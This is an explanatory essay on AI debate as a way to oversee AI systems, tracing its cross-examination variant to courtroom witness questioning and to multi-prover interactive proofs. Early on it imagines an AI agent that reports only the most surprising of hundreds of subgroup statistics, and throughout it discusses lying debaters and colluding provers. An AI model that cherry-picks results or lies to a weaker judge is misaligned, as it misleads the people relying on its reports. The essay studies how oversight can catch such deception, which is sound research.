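# Cross-examination in AI debate and its sources in courts and multi-prover proofs

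## AI debate, judges and provers

AI debate is a proposed method for training and supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check unaided. Two AI systems argue about a question in front of a weaker judge, usually a person, who decides which argued better. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) while working at OpenAI. Two years later, Barnes and Christiano added a form of cross-examination, in which one debater may question copies of the other that cannot communicate with each other. This resembles both the questioning of witnesses in court and a kind of mathematical proof in which a verifier questions several provers who are kept apart.

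AI debate addresses a problem with feedback. Developers train AI systems partly by scoring their outputs and making high-scoring outputs more likely, which works only if the scorer can tell good work from bad. For some tasks, a person can show the system what to do. For others, such as making an oddly shaped robot do a backflip, a person cannot perform the task but can recognize success. Irving and colleagues were concerned with harder tasks, where a person cannot tell whether a finished answer is right because the work is too difficult to follow or the flaw too subtle to notice.

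Length alone can cause this. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, consider a language model that drafts a long legal contract. Misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, so a lawyer would have to read every passage carefully to produce one training label. Other flaws are hard to detect from the text. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, imagine an AI agent conducting a quantitative social science study. The agent could compute hundreds of statistics on different subgroups and report only the most surprising one, and a reader of the paper might see nothing wrong.

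Software can check a mathematical proof that people cannot understand, but no program can confirm in the same way that a contract protects the client or that a claim in social science is true. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the proof, released in November 2026, runs to about 60,000 pages and that mathematicians cannot make sense of it. The proof is nonetheless correct. Its author wrote it in the proof-checking language Lean, and the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library confirmed it the day after its release. Even in mathematics, some human judgment remains. *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (Gasarch, 2026) points out that someone may translate a theorem into Lean wrongly, in which case the software verifies a different theorem from the one intended.

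### The debate game

The simplest version of the game has five steps.

1. Both debaters receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may agree.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as to favour whoever said the most useful true thing.
5. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one debater gains exactly what the other loses, so each debater's training pushes it to win as often as possible.

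Once training is over, users can stop after the second step and take the answer.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice, the first debater, says Alaska, and Bob says Bali. The judge leans towards Bob because Bali sounds warmer, until Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A debater that drops its argument and switches to Hawaii loses. The full case for either destination is a large tree of points and counterpoints, and the debate follows a single path through it, leaving out points such as Bali's beaches and Alaska's summers. The judge has reason to trust such a short exchange only if both debaters are strong, because a strong opponent would have attacked the weakest point.

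Unlike in a trial, no one assigns the debaters a side. Both may defend the same answer, and neither has to defend a false one.

The game is most exact in a debate about counting primes. In a small version, the question is how many primes there are below 16. The true answer is six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice claims seven. The rules require her to split the claim, so she says that four of the primes are below 8 and three are between 8 and 15. The first figure is right, so the second must be wrong, because two correct counts cannot add up to a wrong total. Bob challenges the upper half. Alice splits it into one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob challenges 12–15. She then claims one prime in 12–13 and one in 14–15, and Bob challenges the last pair. Alice must now name the prime in that pair, and she names 15. The judge divides 15 by 3, and Bob wins.

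Sixteen numbers took four splits. The 2ⁿ numbers that can be written with n binary digits take n splits, so a debate about the primes among 2¹⁰⁰ numbers (about 10³⁰) takes 100 splits. The judge checks one addition at each split, and at the end tests one number for primality, which a computer can do quickly. The fastest counting method that Irving and colleagues cite would need about 10¹⁵ steps. If Alice had told the truth at the start, every split would also have been true, and Bob would have had no error to point to.

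### Whether lies are easier to refute than to tell

The central claim of "AI safety via debate" is that in the debate game it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie", and the whole proposal depends on it. When the debate is about how many primes lie in a range, the claim follows from arithmetic, because if the total is wrong, the count for at least one part of the range must also be wrong. Debates about a contract or a vacation have no comparable guarantee, and the paper describes whether the claim holds in a given setting as an empirical matter.

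"AI safety via debate" reports an experiment on debate using small images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that saw only a few pixels of each image. Two debaters saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. Given six random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest one won on 88.9% of the images. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%.

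In those debates the liar had to name its false digit before the first pixel was revealed. When the experimenters dropped that rule and let the liar win on any wrong guess by the judge, the honest debater's win rate fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. So making the liar commit to one digit before it knew which pixels its opponent would reveal accounted for about half of the improvement over random pixels with six pixels, and more than two thirds with four. The experiment is limited evidence about debates in ordinary language, because a revealed pixel, unlike a statement, cannot be false or ambiguous.

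If Alice opens with a falsehood that a human judge already believes, Bob may be unable to change the judge's mind. People also tend to rate arguments by whether they like the conclusion. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate needs two equally able systems, at least one of them truthful, which they doubt is realistic. Equal ability is easier to arrange, since developers can have the same model play both sides. Truthfulness has to come from training, which will produce it only where the central claim is true.

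### Provers and verifiers

Complexity theory, the study of how hard computational problems are, had a model of this situation decades before AI debate. In an interactive proof, a computationally powerful prover exchanges messages with a much weaker verifier and tries to convince it that a statement is true. The verifier has no reason to trust the prover, so a useful protocol needs two properties. Completeness means that if the statement is true, a prover that follows the rules will convince the verifier with high probability. Soundness means that if the statement is false, any prover, even one that cheats, has only a low probability of convincing the verifier.

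Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend the definitions to debate, where there are two provers, A arguing that the answer is yes and B arguing that it is no. A debate protocol has completeness c if, whenever the answer is yes, an honest A gets a yes verdict with probability at least c against every possible B. It has soundness s if, whenever the answer is no, an honest B keeps the probability of a yes verdict to at most s against every possible A. They require c to be above one half and s below it, so repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict widens the gap between the two probabilities. The prime-counting debate has the best possible values, c = 1 and s = 0.

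Under these definitions, soundness in debate depends on B, whereas with a single prover it depends on the verifier's own questions. If B is absent or incompetent, a verifier relying on debate has very little protection.

### Four classes of problem

Complexity theorists measure a problem's difficulty by how the time or memory needed to solve it grows with the input length, n. They treat polynomial growth, such as n² or n³, as manageable, but exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ, soon exceeds what any computer can handle.

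P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Testing a single number for primality is one.

NP is the class of problems where a yes answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. Lance Fortnow's example, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), is finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Anyone given a list of 300 names can check its 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows how to find such a group much faster than by trying them all. As of December 2026, nobody had proved whether P and NP are different, though most experts think they are. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence that they differ at 96%.

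PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Finding perfect play in Go is in PSPACE if the number of moves is limited, because a computer can explore the possible games one at a time and reuse the same memory for each.

NEXP is larger still. A yes answer to an NEXP problem has a proof that may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. For example, a short program might report whether two given members of a social network of 2ⁿ people are friends. The problem is to decide whether all the members can stand in one line so that everyone is next to only friends. A solution would have to name all 2ⁿ people, so a polynomial-time judge could not read it.

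Each of these classes contains the ones before it, and complexity theorists suspect that all four are different.

### Why debate reaches PSPACE

Irving and colleagues study how much a judge gains from debate by replacing the human judge with an arbitrary polynomial-time program, H. On its own, H can answer the questions in P. If an AI system, Alice, proposes a solution x to a question q and H only checks it, H can answer the questions in NP, written ∃x H(q, x), or "there is an x that H accepts". If an opponent, Bob, can reply with y, Alice wins only if there is an x that H accepts whatever Bob replies, written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for every", and when the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, these formulas cover all of PSPACE. The halving trick from the prime debate shows why. A computation with polynomial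 memory may run for exponentially many steps, but the contents of its memory at any one moment are short enough to write down. Alice states the contents at the end and at the midpoint, Bob says which half of the run contains an error, and after polynomially many halvings they disagree about a single step, which the judge can carry out. Debate can't go beyond PSPACE, because a computer with polynomial memory could work out who wins by trying the possible debates one after another.

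If P equaled NP, H could compute alone anything the judge would learn from a debate with any fixed number of statements. In theory, the value of short debates therefore depends on the conjecture that P does not equal NP, which few experts doubt.

The theorem also requires optimal play. The debaters have unlimited computing power and never miss a winning statement, and the judge, though limited, makes no mistakes. In the prime debate, Bob can point to the false half only if he knows the true counts, and for large n no real system could work them out. Brown-Cohen and colleagues make the same objection to the 2018 game in general, since the honest side may have to simulate an exponentially long computation. They designed protocols in which it needs only a polynomial number of steps. Developers would approximate optimal play by having a model debate itself repeatedly, but Irving and colleagues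 knew of no theory that guarantees such training will settle on honest play. They describe the complexity classes as "analogies only" and do not expect practical systems to solve everything in PSPACE. They conclude, more modestly, that a weak judge need not, in principle, limit what a well-trained system can safely be asked to do.

### Human judgment as an oracle

In the formal model, H is a program whose code a debater can inspect, but nobody has the code for a lawyer's opinion that a clause is fair. Theorists therefore represent human judgment as an oracle, a black box that takes a question and returns an answer, usually yes or no, without showing how it got there. Chen and colleagues note that an oracle can also stand for an outside source of information such as the web. In the training setup that Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe, the debaters use what they have already learned about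 people to predict what a person would answer, and only the judge's queries go to an actual human. The number of those queries measures how much human supervision the setup requires.

The debate theorem still holds when an oracle is added. If the last disputed step is a question to the oracle, the judge can ask it directly. Theorems that stay true when every party has the same oracle are said to relativise, and many famous results about interactive proofs do not. A single prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier of any true answer in PSPACE, but the proof uses the inner workings of the computation, and the theorem can fail when an oracle is added. Chen and colleagues say this is why researchers turned to a second, opposing prover.

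An oracle still answers precise questions, and Alice's claims about primes were also precise, so once she had said "three", she could not later claim to have meant two. A debater using ordinary language can more easily change what it claims to have meant, and cross-examination makes this harder. Irving and colleagues already thought that debate could learn from the courts, where experts explain technical matters to jurors who know nothing about them. Multi-prover proofs are a different precedent, in which the verifier compares the answers of provers that cannot confer. The question is whether AI debate gets the same device from both sources or two devices that share a name.

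## How courts question witnesses and how well it works

Courts with adversarial trials, such as those of England and the United States, test witnesses in two ways. The opposing side's lawyer cross-examines the witness, often in front of a jury. Judges also keep witnesses out of the courtroom until they testify, so that they cannot fit their accounts to what others have said. Lawyers use "cross-examination" only for the hostile questioning, but the most famous ancient story of a lie exposed in court, that of Susanna and the elders, depends almost entirely on keeping two witnesses apart.

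### Questioning by the opposing side

The side that calls a witness asks its questions first, in direct examination, and then the other side cross-examines. *Disorder in the courtroom* (Zajac, O'Neill and Hayne, 2012), a review of research on child witnesses, gives cross-examination two purposes. The lawyer tries to get the witness to agree to facts that help the lawyer's own side, and tries to discredit whatever hurts it. Neither purpose is to find out what happened. A lawyer doing the job well will attack accurate testimony as readily as false testimony, so cross-examination can help the jury find the truth only by letting them see which attacks succeed.

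In US federal courts, Rule 611 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, as reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Federal Rules of Evidence*, says that cross-examination should keep to the subjects of the direct examination and matters affecting the witness's credibility. Courts should ordinarily allow the cross-examiner to ask leading questions, which suggest their own answer, such as "You weren't wearing your glasses, were you?" Lawyers usually may not ask their own witnesses leading questions, because those witnesses might adopt the suggested answer. According to *§ 20.03 Leading Questions*, the law assumes that a witness is less open to suggestion on cross-examination. That psychological assumption may or may not be true. One exception to the rule arises when a patient suing a doctor calls the doctor to the stand. The doctor's own lawyer then does the cross-examining, and the judge should not allow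 that lawyer to ask leading questions.

Leading questions also give the lawyer control. Zajac and colleagues found legal writers who describe open questions as "disastrous" in cross-examination, because the witness may volunteer something harmful. Textbooks advise lawyers to take their own witnesses through events in order but to approach the other side's witnesses indirectly. Cross-examiners often jump between topics without warning so that the witness cannot see where the questions are heading.

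Suppose a driver testifies that a cyclist rode through a red light, and the opposing lawyer has a police report in which the driver said he never saw the light. The lawyer first asks whether he had a clear view of the junction, whether he was watching the light as he approached, and whether he has been sure of this from the beginning. The lawyer brings out the report only after the driver has said yes to all three. Each "yes" removes an excuse he could have given if he had seen the report first, such as that he glanced at the light late or that the officer misheard him. The order of the questions makes him commit to one version before he knows which part of it the lawyer will attack.

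Rule 613 governs the last step. The lawyer may question the witness about an earlier statement without showing it to him, but must show it to the opposing lawyer on request. Before proving the statement with other evidence, such as the police report itself, the lawyer must give the witness a chance to explain or deny it, unless the court orders otherwise. Counsel Stack dates this version to December 2024.

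### Keeping witnesses apart

In the Greek version of the Book of Daniel, Susanna is a married woman in Babylon. Two elders, who are also judges, surprise her in her garden as she is about to bathe and threaten to accuse her of adultery unless she sleeps with them. She refuses. They testify that they saw her under a tree with a young man who got away, and the assembly condemns her to death. Daniel, then a youth, has the elders separated and asks each of them which tree it was. One says a mastic and the other an oak. The assembly puts the elders to death instead of Susanna.

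Daniel asks each accuser a single plain question, without wearing him down or leading him, and gets his evidence by comparing their answers. Computer scientists use a similar scene, with two suspects in separate rooms, to explain multi-prover proofs. The method would not have caught a lone accuser, who could have named any tree in the garden. It would also have failed if the two men had agreed on a tree beforehand, though a question about something else might still have exposed them.

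The story also assumes that honest witnesses would have agreed. Daniel tells the first elder that he has lied before the second has answered. A real judge has to consider how often truthful people would contradict each other about a tree. Suppose a judge separately asks two people the same five questions, each with four equally plausible answers. Two unprepared liars who guess independently will match on all five about once in a thousand attempts (1 in 4⁵, or 1,024). Two honest people who agree on any given question 90% of the time will match on all five only 59% of the time. If the judge treats one mismatch as proof of lying, nearly every unprepared pair of liars will fail, but so will about four in ten honest pairs. In proof-system terms, the test has good soundness against unprepared liars but poor completeness, and it has no soundness against liars who agreed on all five answers beforehand.

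According to Counsel Stack's *Rule 615*, a judge in a US federal court must exclude witnesses from the courtroom if either party asks, so that they cannot hear each other testify. Crushendo's study guide *FRE 615 Excluding Witnesses* lists four exceptions: a party who is a person, one representative of an organisation that is a party, anyone whose presence is essential to a party's case, and anyone a statute allows to stay. A criminal defendant can therefore listen to every prosecution witness before testifying.

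A witness kept out of the courtroom can still ask someone what was said inside, or read the transcript that evening. An amendment to Rule 615 addresses this, and it took effect on December 1, 2023, according to the Federalist Society's *A Brief Guide to the 2023 Amendments*. An exclusion order by itself now only keeps witnesses out of the room. A judge who also wants to stop them from learning about the testimony in other ways must say so in a further order. Even then, witnesses may already have talked to each other in the months before the trial, and Rule 615 does not require lawyers to ask each of them the same unexpected question, as Daniel did.

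A lawyer can keep witnesses apart and also surprise them with an earlier statement. The original committee note to Rule 613, reproduced in Justia's *Rule 613*, gives the example of several colluding witnesses who once made a joint statement that contradicts their present story. If the lawyer confronts the first witness with the statement, the others may hear about it and prepare an explanation. According to the note, the lawyer could instead examine all of them before revealing it. The rule then required that witnesses get a chance to explain, but did not say when. The 2024 wording puts the explanation first by default, which makes this tactic harder, though a court can still permit it.

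### What Wigmore and the Supreme Court claimed

John Henry Wigmore, an American legal scholar whose treatise on evidence first appeared in 1904, called cross-examination the "greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth". He granted that a skilful lawyer could use it to make truth look like falsehood, but thought that proper control could remedy this. American judges have quoted the phrase ever since. In *Watkins v. Sowders* (1981), the US Supreme Court cited it when it held that cross-examination was enough to test the reliability of eyewitness identifications.

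*Crawford v. Washington* (2004) strengthened the right to cross-examine witnesses. Michael Crawford had stabbed a man who allegedly tried to rape his wife, Sylvia. She did not testify at his trial, but the prosecution played the jury a recording of her describing the stabbing to the police, and Crawford's lawyer could not cross-examine her. The Washington Supreme Court upheld the conviction because it found her statement reliable. The US Supreme Court reversed. Justice Scalia's opinion for the Court relied on the Sixth Amendment, which gives a criminal defendant the right to confront opposing witnesses.

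For 24 years before *Crawford*, courts could admit an absent witness's statement under *Ohio v. Roberts* if a judge found enough signs that it was trustworthy. Justia's *Confrontation* traces how the Court abandoned that test. In Scalia's reading, the Constitution requires that a statement's reliability be determined by "testing in the crucible of cross-examination", not by a judge's assessment.

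*Crawford* is a ruling about a defendant's rights, so it would stand even if cross-examination were bad at exposing lies. Wigmore's claim about what cross-examination does to witnesses holds only if lying witnesses do worse under questioning than truthful ones and a jury can see the difference.

### Why questioning should be harder on liars

Sanchirico (2004) gives the most developed explanation of why liars might do worse, in *Evidence, Procedure, and the Upside of Cognitive Error*. He argues that people's cognitive weaknesses are useful to courts because they make it hard to lie well. Other legal scholars who write about psychology mostly complain about these weaknesses, which include noticing little, remembering less and being confident about things one never saw.

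The people who know most about a disputed event are usually the parties themselves, or people close to them, and they have reasons to slant their accounts. Courts therefore need a way to test what they say. Sanchirico considers several methods, including oaths, trial by ordeal, the witness's manner, the polygraph and the threat of prosecution for perjury, and settles on examining the content of the testimony. A court can check how detailed an account is and how consistent it is, both with itself and with facts the court knows from elsewhere.

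Someone who was at a dinner can recall the table, the weather and the journey home, and these details fit together because they come from the same evening. A person inventing the dinner has to make up each detail and check it against the others. Ten invented details form 45 pairs, any of which might clash, and twenty form 190. Working memory, which holds information while people think, has room for about seven items and keeps them only for seconds. The inventor can memorise a story in advance, but that takes effort, and they may not be able to recall it when they need it.

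Preparation helps liars up to a point. They can construct the story at leisure, rehearse it with a lawyer, and work out answers to the questions they expect. Keeping witnesses out of the courtroom makes this harder, since a witness who does not know what the others have said must prepare for many more possibilities. Live questioning makes it harder still, because the lawyer can ask something nobody anticipated and choose each question based on the last answer. The witness has to reply, and grows tired after some hours.

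People also write things down because they cannot remember everything, and their diaries and notes become evidence. Sanchirico argues that the law makes the contest even more uneven by adding to the mental load of witnesses who may be insincere and reducing it for others. Notes that a witness used to prepare may have to be disclosed in court, while the lawyer's working papers have more protection.

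If this is right, surprise matters much more than hostility, and the test works because human memory and attention are limited. A liar with perfect recall and unlimited time to plan could answer any number of questions without a contradiction. The account doesn't explain how the test would expose a witness who is sincerely wrong, and it assumes that honest people will stand by what they remember when a lawyer challenges them. Most of the experiments have tested that assumption.

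### Honest witnesses who give way

Zajac and Hayne took 5- and 6-year-olds on a surprise trip to a police station. Six weeks later, the children told an interviewer what they remembered and answered four yes-or-no questions about the trip. Eight months after that, they watched the video of this interview, and a second interviewer tried to talk them out of all four answers, whether or not the answers were right. If a child had said that she tried on handcuffs, the interviewer asked her to confirm it, asked several confusing or leading questions, and then told her that it had not happened and that somebody must have told her to say so. Much of the wording came from court transcripts.

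The experiment, published in 2003, involved 46 children, according to Knowt's study notes, *Overview of Cross-Examination and Child Testimony*. Zajac and colleagues report that 85% of the children changed at least one answer and a third changed all four. They were as likely to abandon a correct answer as a mistaken one, and by the end their accuracy was no better than chance, even among those who had begun with four correct answers.

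In this experiment, a retraction gave no information about whether the original answer was true, because true and false answers were equally likely to be retracted. A juror might well take a retraction as a sign that the original testimony was false.

The children still remembered the right answers but had given them up under pressure. When O'Neill and Zajac repeated the procedure in 2012, they gave some children a second round of ordinary questions instead of a cross-examination. Accuracy fell in both groups, but it fell several times further in the cross-examined group. Righarts and colleagues cross-examined some children within three days of their first interview and others after eight months, and found no difference in how badly they did. A week later, an adult who had been on the trip asked the original questions again, and the children's accuracy returned to its earlier level.

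Some witnesses also misunderstand the questions. Perry and colleagues showed children a video and asked about it either simply or in the style of a courtroom lawyer, with double negatives and several questions in one. When children thought they had understood a lawyer-style question, they actually had only 54% of the time. More than 90% correctly judged whether they had understood the simple questions.

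When Zajac and Hayne repeated the police station experiment with 9- and 10-year-olds, the children changed fewer answers than younger children had, and they changed more of their wrong answers than their right ones. They still changed 43% of their correct answers. In one set of transcripts from real trials, 75% of the children, who were aged 5 to 13 and testified that someone had sexually abused them, changed some part of their evidence during cross-examination. Nobody can tell from a transcript which version was true, which is why researchers stage events.

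*Intermediaries and cross-examination resilience in children* (Henry, Crane and colleagues, 2021) tested questioning by real lawyers rather than psychologists reading from a script. It used six barristers, the lawyers who argue cases in English courts, each with 5 to 21 years of criminal law experience. The researchers had staged a minor theft during a talk, in which one speaker took the other's keys or phone. About 11 months later, 176 children, by then aged 7 to 12, listened to a recording of their first interview, as real witnesses do, and were then cross-examined by one of the barristers. The barristers had a statement from the "defendant" containing seven false claims, and could press these claims however they liked. Although the children had just refreshed their memories, 94% of them agreed with at least one false claim. Agreeing with a single claim was enough to be counted, so the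 figure does not mean that the children abandoned their accounts as a whole.

Some of the children had help from a registered intermediary, a professional who assesses how a vulnerable witness communicates and advises the lawyers on how to phrase questions. Those children gave in significantly less often. A court can therefore reduce the damage by changing how lawyers ask questions, without giving up cross-examination.

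Adults also change their evidence under cross-examination. In *The effect of cross-examination on the accuracy of adult eyewitness testimony*, Valentine and Maras (2011) showed 22 students a video of a staged theft. About four weeks later, a trainee barrister cross-examined them, knowing that changes to four points in their evidence would help an imaginary client. Sixteen students changed at least one point, three changed three, and nobody changed all four. Overall accuracy dropped by 26%. The sample is small, and other experiments with adults have given mixed results. Questions containing "not" reliably confuse people, since a "yes" to "Is it not right that the car was blue?" can mean that the car was blue or that it wasn't. Leading questions have sometimes done no harm to adults' accuracy, particularly when they had already recorded what they remembered.

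The experiments differ from a real trial in several ways. Most of the children had enjoyed the event they were asked about, the interviewers questioned them at school, and no one's liberty depended on the answers. A real cross-examination can last for hours in a room that children find frightening, which should make them more likely to give in to the lawyer's suggestions. But a witness who knows how much is at stake may be more determined to hold firm, and no ethical experiment can reproduce those stakes. Even so, the legal assumption that an opposing lawyer's suggestions have little effect on a witness is plainly wrong for young children and doubtful for adults.

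### Liars, alone and in pairs

Cross-examination could still be worth using if it made liars change their accounts more often than honest people. Fogliati and Bussey (2015), in *The effects of cross-examination on children's coached reports*, tested Wigmore's claim directly. They staged an event for 149 children in two age groups, averaging about 6 and 9. Adults coached some of the children to report wrongdoing they had not seen, and others to deny wrongdoing they had seen. The rest saw the wrongdoing and received no coaching. All the children went through a direct examination, followed by either a second direct examination or a cross-examination.

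Most of the coached children told the lie in the first interview. More of them told the truth about the wrongdoing under cross-examination than under a second direct examination, as Wigmore would have expected. But cross-examination also led uncoached children to retract true allegations and made children less accurate about neutral parts of the event.

A jury can use responses to cross-examination to judge a witness's honesty only if liars and truth-tellers respond differently. In *The Diagnostic Value of Children's Responses to Cross-Examination Questioning*, Zajac, Irvine and colleagues (2016) had 65 children aged 6 to 11 play computer games with a parent. Half of the parents, working with the researchers, coached their children to claim that two activities had taken place when they had not. For the other half, both activities had taken place. The researchers then challenged the 56 children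 who said that both had occurred, so the liars and truth-tellers had all given the same answers beforehand. When challenged, the liars became more accurate and the truth-tellers became less accurate by a corresponding amount, and the responses did not distinguish the two groups.

Every child had said yes, and the challenges pushed them all towards no, which was the truth only for the liars. Equally strong challenges would produce these results even if lying made no difference to how easily a child gives in to questioning. Some of what looks like cross-examination drawing out the truth may therefore be the same compliance that makes honest children recant.

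Neutral questions did less harm, but they did not expose the liars either. The children mostly repeated their earlier statements, whether true or false.

Coached 6-year-olds differ greatly from the witness Wigmore had in mind, an adult with something to hide facing an experienced lawyer. Psychologists have hardly studied such witnesses under cross-examination. Trial lawyers tell many stories of liars who broke down on the stand, but these leave out the liars who didn't break down and the honest witnesses who did. There is therefore very little evidence for or against Wigmore's claim about the kind of witness he had in mind.

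There is better evidence on liars who have to agree with each other. Vrij, Leal and colleagues (2009), in *Outsmarting the Liars*, separately interviewed the members of pairs about a restaurant lunch they said they had eaten together. Some pairs had been there and others were lying. The interviewer opened with questions that liars would expect, moved on to questions about space and time that they probably would not, and then asked each person to draw the layout of the restaurant. Two people inventing a lunch may well agree on what they ate, but they are less likely to have settled where their table stood in relation to the door.

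As Vrij and colleagues predicted, the liars' answers matched less well than the truth-tellers', but only on the unexpected questions. By comparing answers to those questions, they could classify up to 80% of liars and truth-tellers correctly, with drawings working best. Separating the members of each pair was not enough by itself, since all the pairs were separated throughout and the expected questions still did not distinguish liars from truth-tellers. The interviewers did not apply the pressure of a cross-examination, so the method did not depend on an honest person standing up to a lawyer.

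A test that is right 80% of the time would be weak evidence in court. If ten of 100 pairs of witnesses were lying, and the test were equally accurate for lying and honest pairs, it would flag eight of the lying pairs and 18 of the 90 honest ones. Fewer than a third of the flagged pairs would be lying. The 80% figure was also the best result. It came from drawings, and the liars had to invent only a single lunch and had limited reason to prepare thoroughly.

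Liars prepare for interviews, which threatens the method. Vrij, Mann and colleagues, in *Getting into the minds of pairs of liars and truth tellers*, gave 20 lying pairs and 20 truthful pairs the chance to prepare for an interview about where they had been, and more of the lying pairs than the truthful pairs took it. The questioner needs to ask about details that honest people would have noticed but liars have not thought of. Such details are limited, because even honest people can't be expected to remember the colour of every chair.

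Evidence that unexpected questions help detect a liar acting alone is weaker. *Detecting false intentions using unanticipated questions* describes an experiment in which some people planned to install a virus on a networked computer and others planned to install presentation software. An interviewer stopped them before they could do it, and those with the virus told a cover story. Neither human coders nor software found a difference between the groups in how plausible or detailed their answers were, although earlier experiments on intentions had found differences. The result does not count directly against the restaurant study, because these people had no shared past event to recall and nobody compared their answers with a partner's.

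The jury also has to notice what the questions reveal. *Can You Remember What Was in Your Pocket When You Were Stung* (Liu, Granhag and colleagues, 2010) found that lying and truthful children differed in how willing they were to answer unanticipated questions. But adults who watched children answer these questions were no better at spotting the liars than adults who watched children answer expected ones. It is much easier for a judge to compare two answers to the same question than to interpret a child's hesitation.

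### Honest witnesses who are mistaken

On Sanchirico's account, a witness who sincerely remembers the wrong face doesn't have the liar's burden of inventing a story, and so can give detailed and consistent answers however long the questioning lasts. A cross-examiner can bring out reasons for doubt, such as poor light, distance or the months since the event. This is useful, but it mostly informs the jury about the circumstances, and it casts just as much doubt on witnesses who saw correctly.

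Questioning may also prompt some people to reconsider. The 9- and 10-year-olds in the repeat of the police station experiment changed a larger share of their errors than of their correct answers, and adults with a good sense of which of their memories are unreliable tend to do the same. But testimony can still become less accurate when this happens. A witness who starts with 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, then changes 30% of the right ones and half of the wrong ones, makes 24 new mistakes and only 10 corrections.

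In a study that Zajac and colleagues also review, Crossman and colleagues had children aged 3 to 5 watch a harmless event, then interviewed them about it repeatedly and suggestively. Three months later, experienced trial lawyers examined and cross-examined 12 of the children without a script. Many of those who had formed false beliefs about the event became accurate under cross-examination. The overall improvement was not statistically significant, but with 12 children, only a very large improvement would have been.

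Separate questioning exposes a mistake only if the witnesses have made different mistakes, and witnesses who talk to each other tend to end up with the same ones. In the experiment by Valentine and Maras, some students watched the video of the theft alone and others watched in pairs. The members of each pair saw slightly different versions without knowing it, then discussed the video. They picked up details from each other and remembered the theft less accurately than those who had watched alone. Their accounts would have agreed on things that one of them had never seen.

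Cross-examination did not correct this. After the trainee barrister's questioning, the students who had watched alone were no more accurate than the pairs, because both groups had changed right answers as well as wrong ones. Separating the students would have helped if it had started before they talked. Police officers can do this by taking each witness's statement at the scene before the witnesses talk to each other. A Rule 615 order comes at trial, months after witnesses have had the chance to talk.

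## Multi-prover interactive proofs

In a multi-prover interactive proof, a verifier questions two or more provers that cannot communicate during questioning, and compares their answers. Courts exclude witnesses from the courtroom to limit how well they can match their stories. The mathematical model gives the provers unlimited computing power and unlimited time to agree on a story beforehand, which is far more preparation than any court would allow. The verifier can still expose a false story because no prover knows what the verifier is asking the others.

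### The 1988 model

Ben-Or, Goldwasser and colleagues (1988) introduced the model in *Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs*. Suppose two provers, Carol and Dave, want a verifier to accept a statement.

1. Carol and Dave agree on any strategy they like. They may also share a long list of random numbers.
2. The verifier separates them. From then on, neither can send the other a message or see the other's exchanges with the verifier.
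3. The verifier tosses coins in private to choose its questions, and puts them to Carol and Dave.
4. The verifier compares the answers and accepts or rejects the statement.

The provers may know the whole procedure, including how likely each question is, but not the results of the verifier's coin flips. The verifier must accept with probability above 2/3 if the statement is true and the provers are honest, and with probability below 1/3 if the statement is false, whatever the provers do.

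Ben-Or and colleagues wanted the model for cryptography. Other researchers had shown that if one-way functions exist, every true statement in NP has a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the verifier but reveals nothing beyond the statement's truth. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody had proved that such functions exist, and the few candidates came almost entirely from number theory, such as multiplying large primes, where reversing the function means factoring the product. With two provers, Ben-Or and colleagues didn't need the assumption and, in their words, "traded" it for "a physical separation between the two provers".

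*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) says that AI is bringing unproved assumptions under increasing scrutiny. One of these assumptions, that elliptic-curve logarithms are hard to compute, was among the candidates on the 1988 list.

The cryptographic construction uses separation to make a prover commit. Carol must commit to a bit, 0 or 1, without showing it, and Dave must reveal it later. They share a random digit r, which is 0, 1 or 2. The verifier tosses a coin and tells only Carol the result. On heads she sends r plus her bit, and on tails she sends her bit minus r, in both cases as a remainder after division by 3. Since r is random, her message doesn't reveal the bit. Dave later sends r, which the verifier uses to recover the bit from Carol's message. To pass off a 1 as a 0, Dave must send r + 1 if the coin showed heads and r − 1 if it showed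 tails. He doesn't know the result, so he succeeds at most half the time, and n repetitions reduce his chance to 1 in 2ⁿ. The separation is necessary because a prover who knew both r and the coin toss could reveal either bit.

To explain the model, Ben-Or and colleagues compare the provers to two suspects who "have worked long and hard to prepare a joint alibi". The interrogator holds them in separate rooms and asks random questions that they cannot anticipate. In *On the Power of Multi-Prover Interactive Protocols*, Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser use a similar example, in which Scotland Yard questions two innocent people about a bank robbery. Being unable to confer helps these suspects, because matching stories are good evidence of the truth only if liars would have had trouble agreeing. The first example illustrates soundness, and the second illustrates completeness.

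### Four points and three colours

Four points are each linked to the other three, making six links. Carol and Dave claim that they have coloured the points red, green and blue so that linked points always differ in colour. The claim is false, because with only three colours two of the four points must share one, and every two points are linked. The verifier tests the claim in rounds, tossing a coin in each round.

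- On heads, it picks one of the four points at random, asks both provers for its colour, and requires the same answer.
- On tails, it picks one of the six links at random, asks Carol about one end and Dave about the other, and requires different answers.

Carol hears only a question such as "What colour is point 3?" She cannot tell whether Dave is asked about the same point or a different one. *Practical Relativistic Zero-Knowledge for NP* (2019) describes this test for colourings in general.

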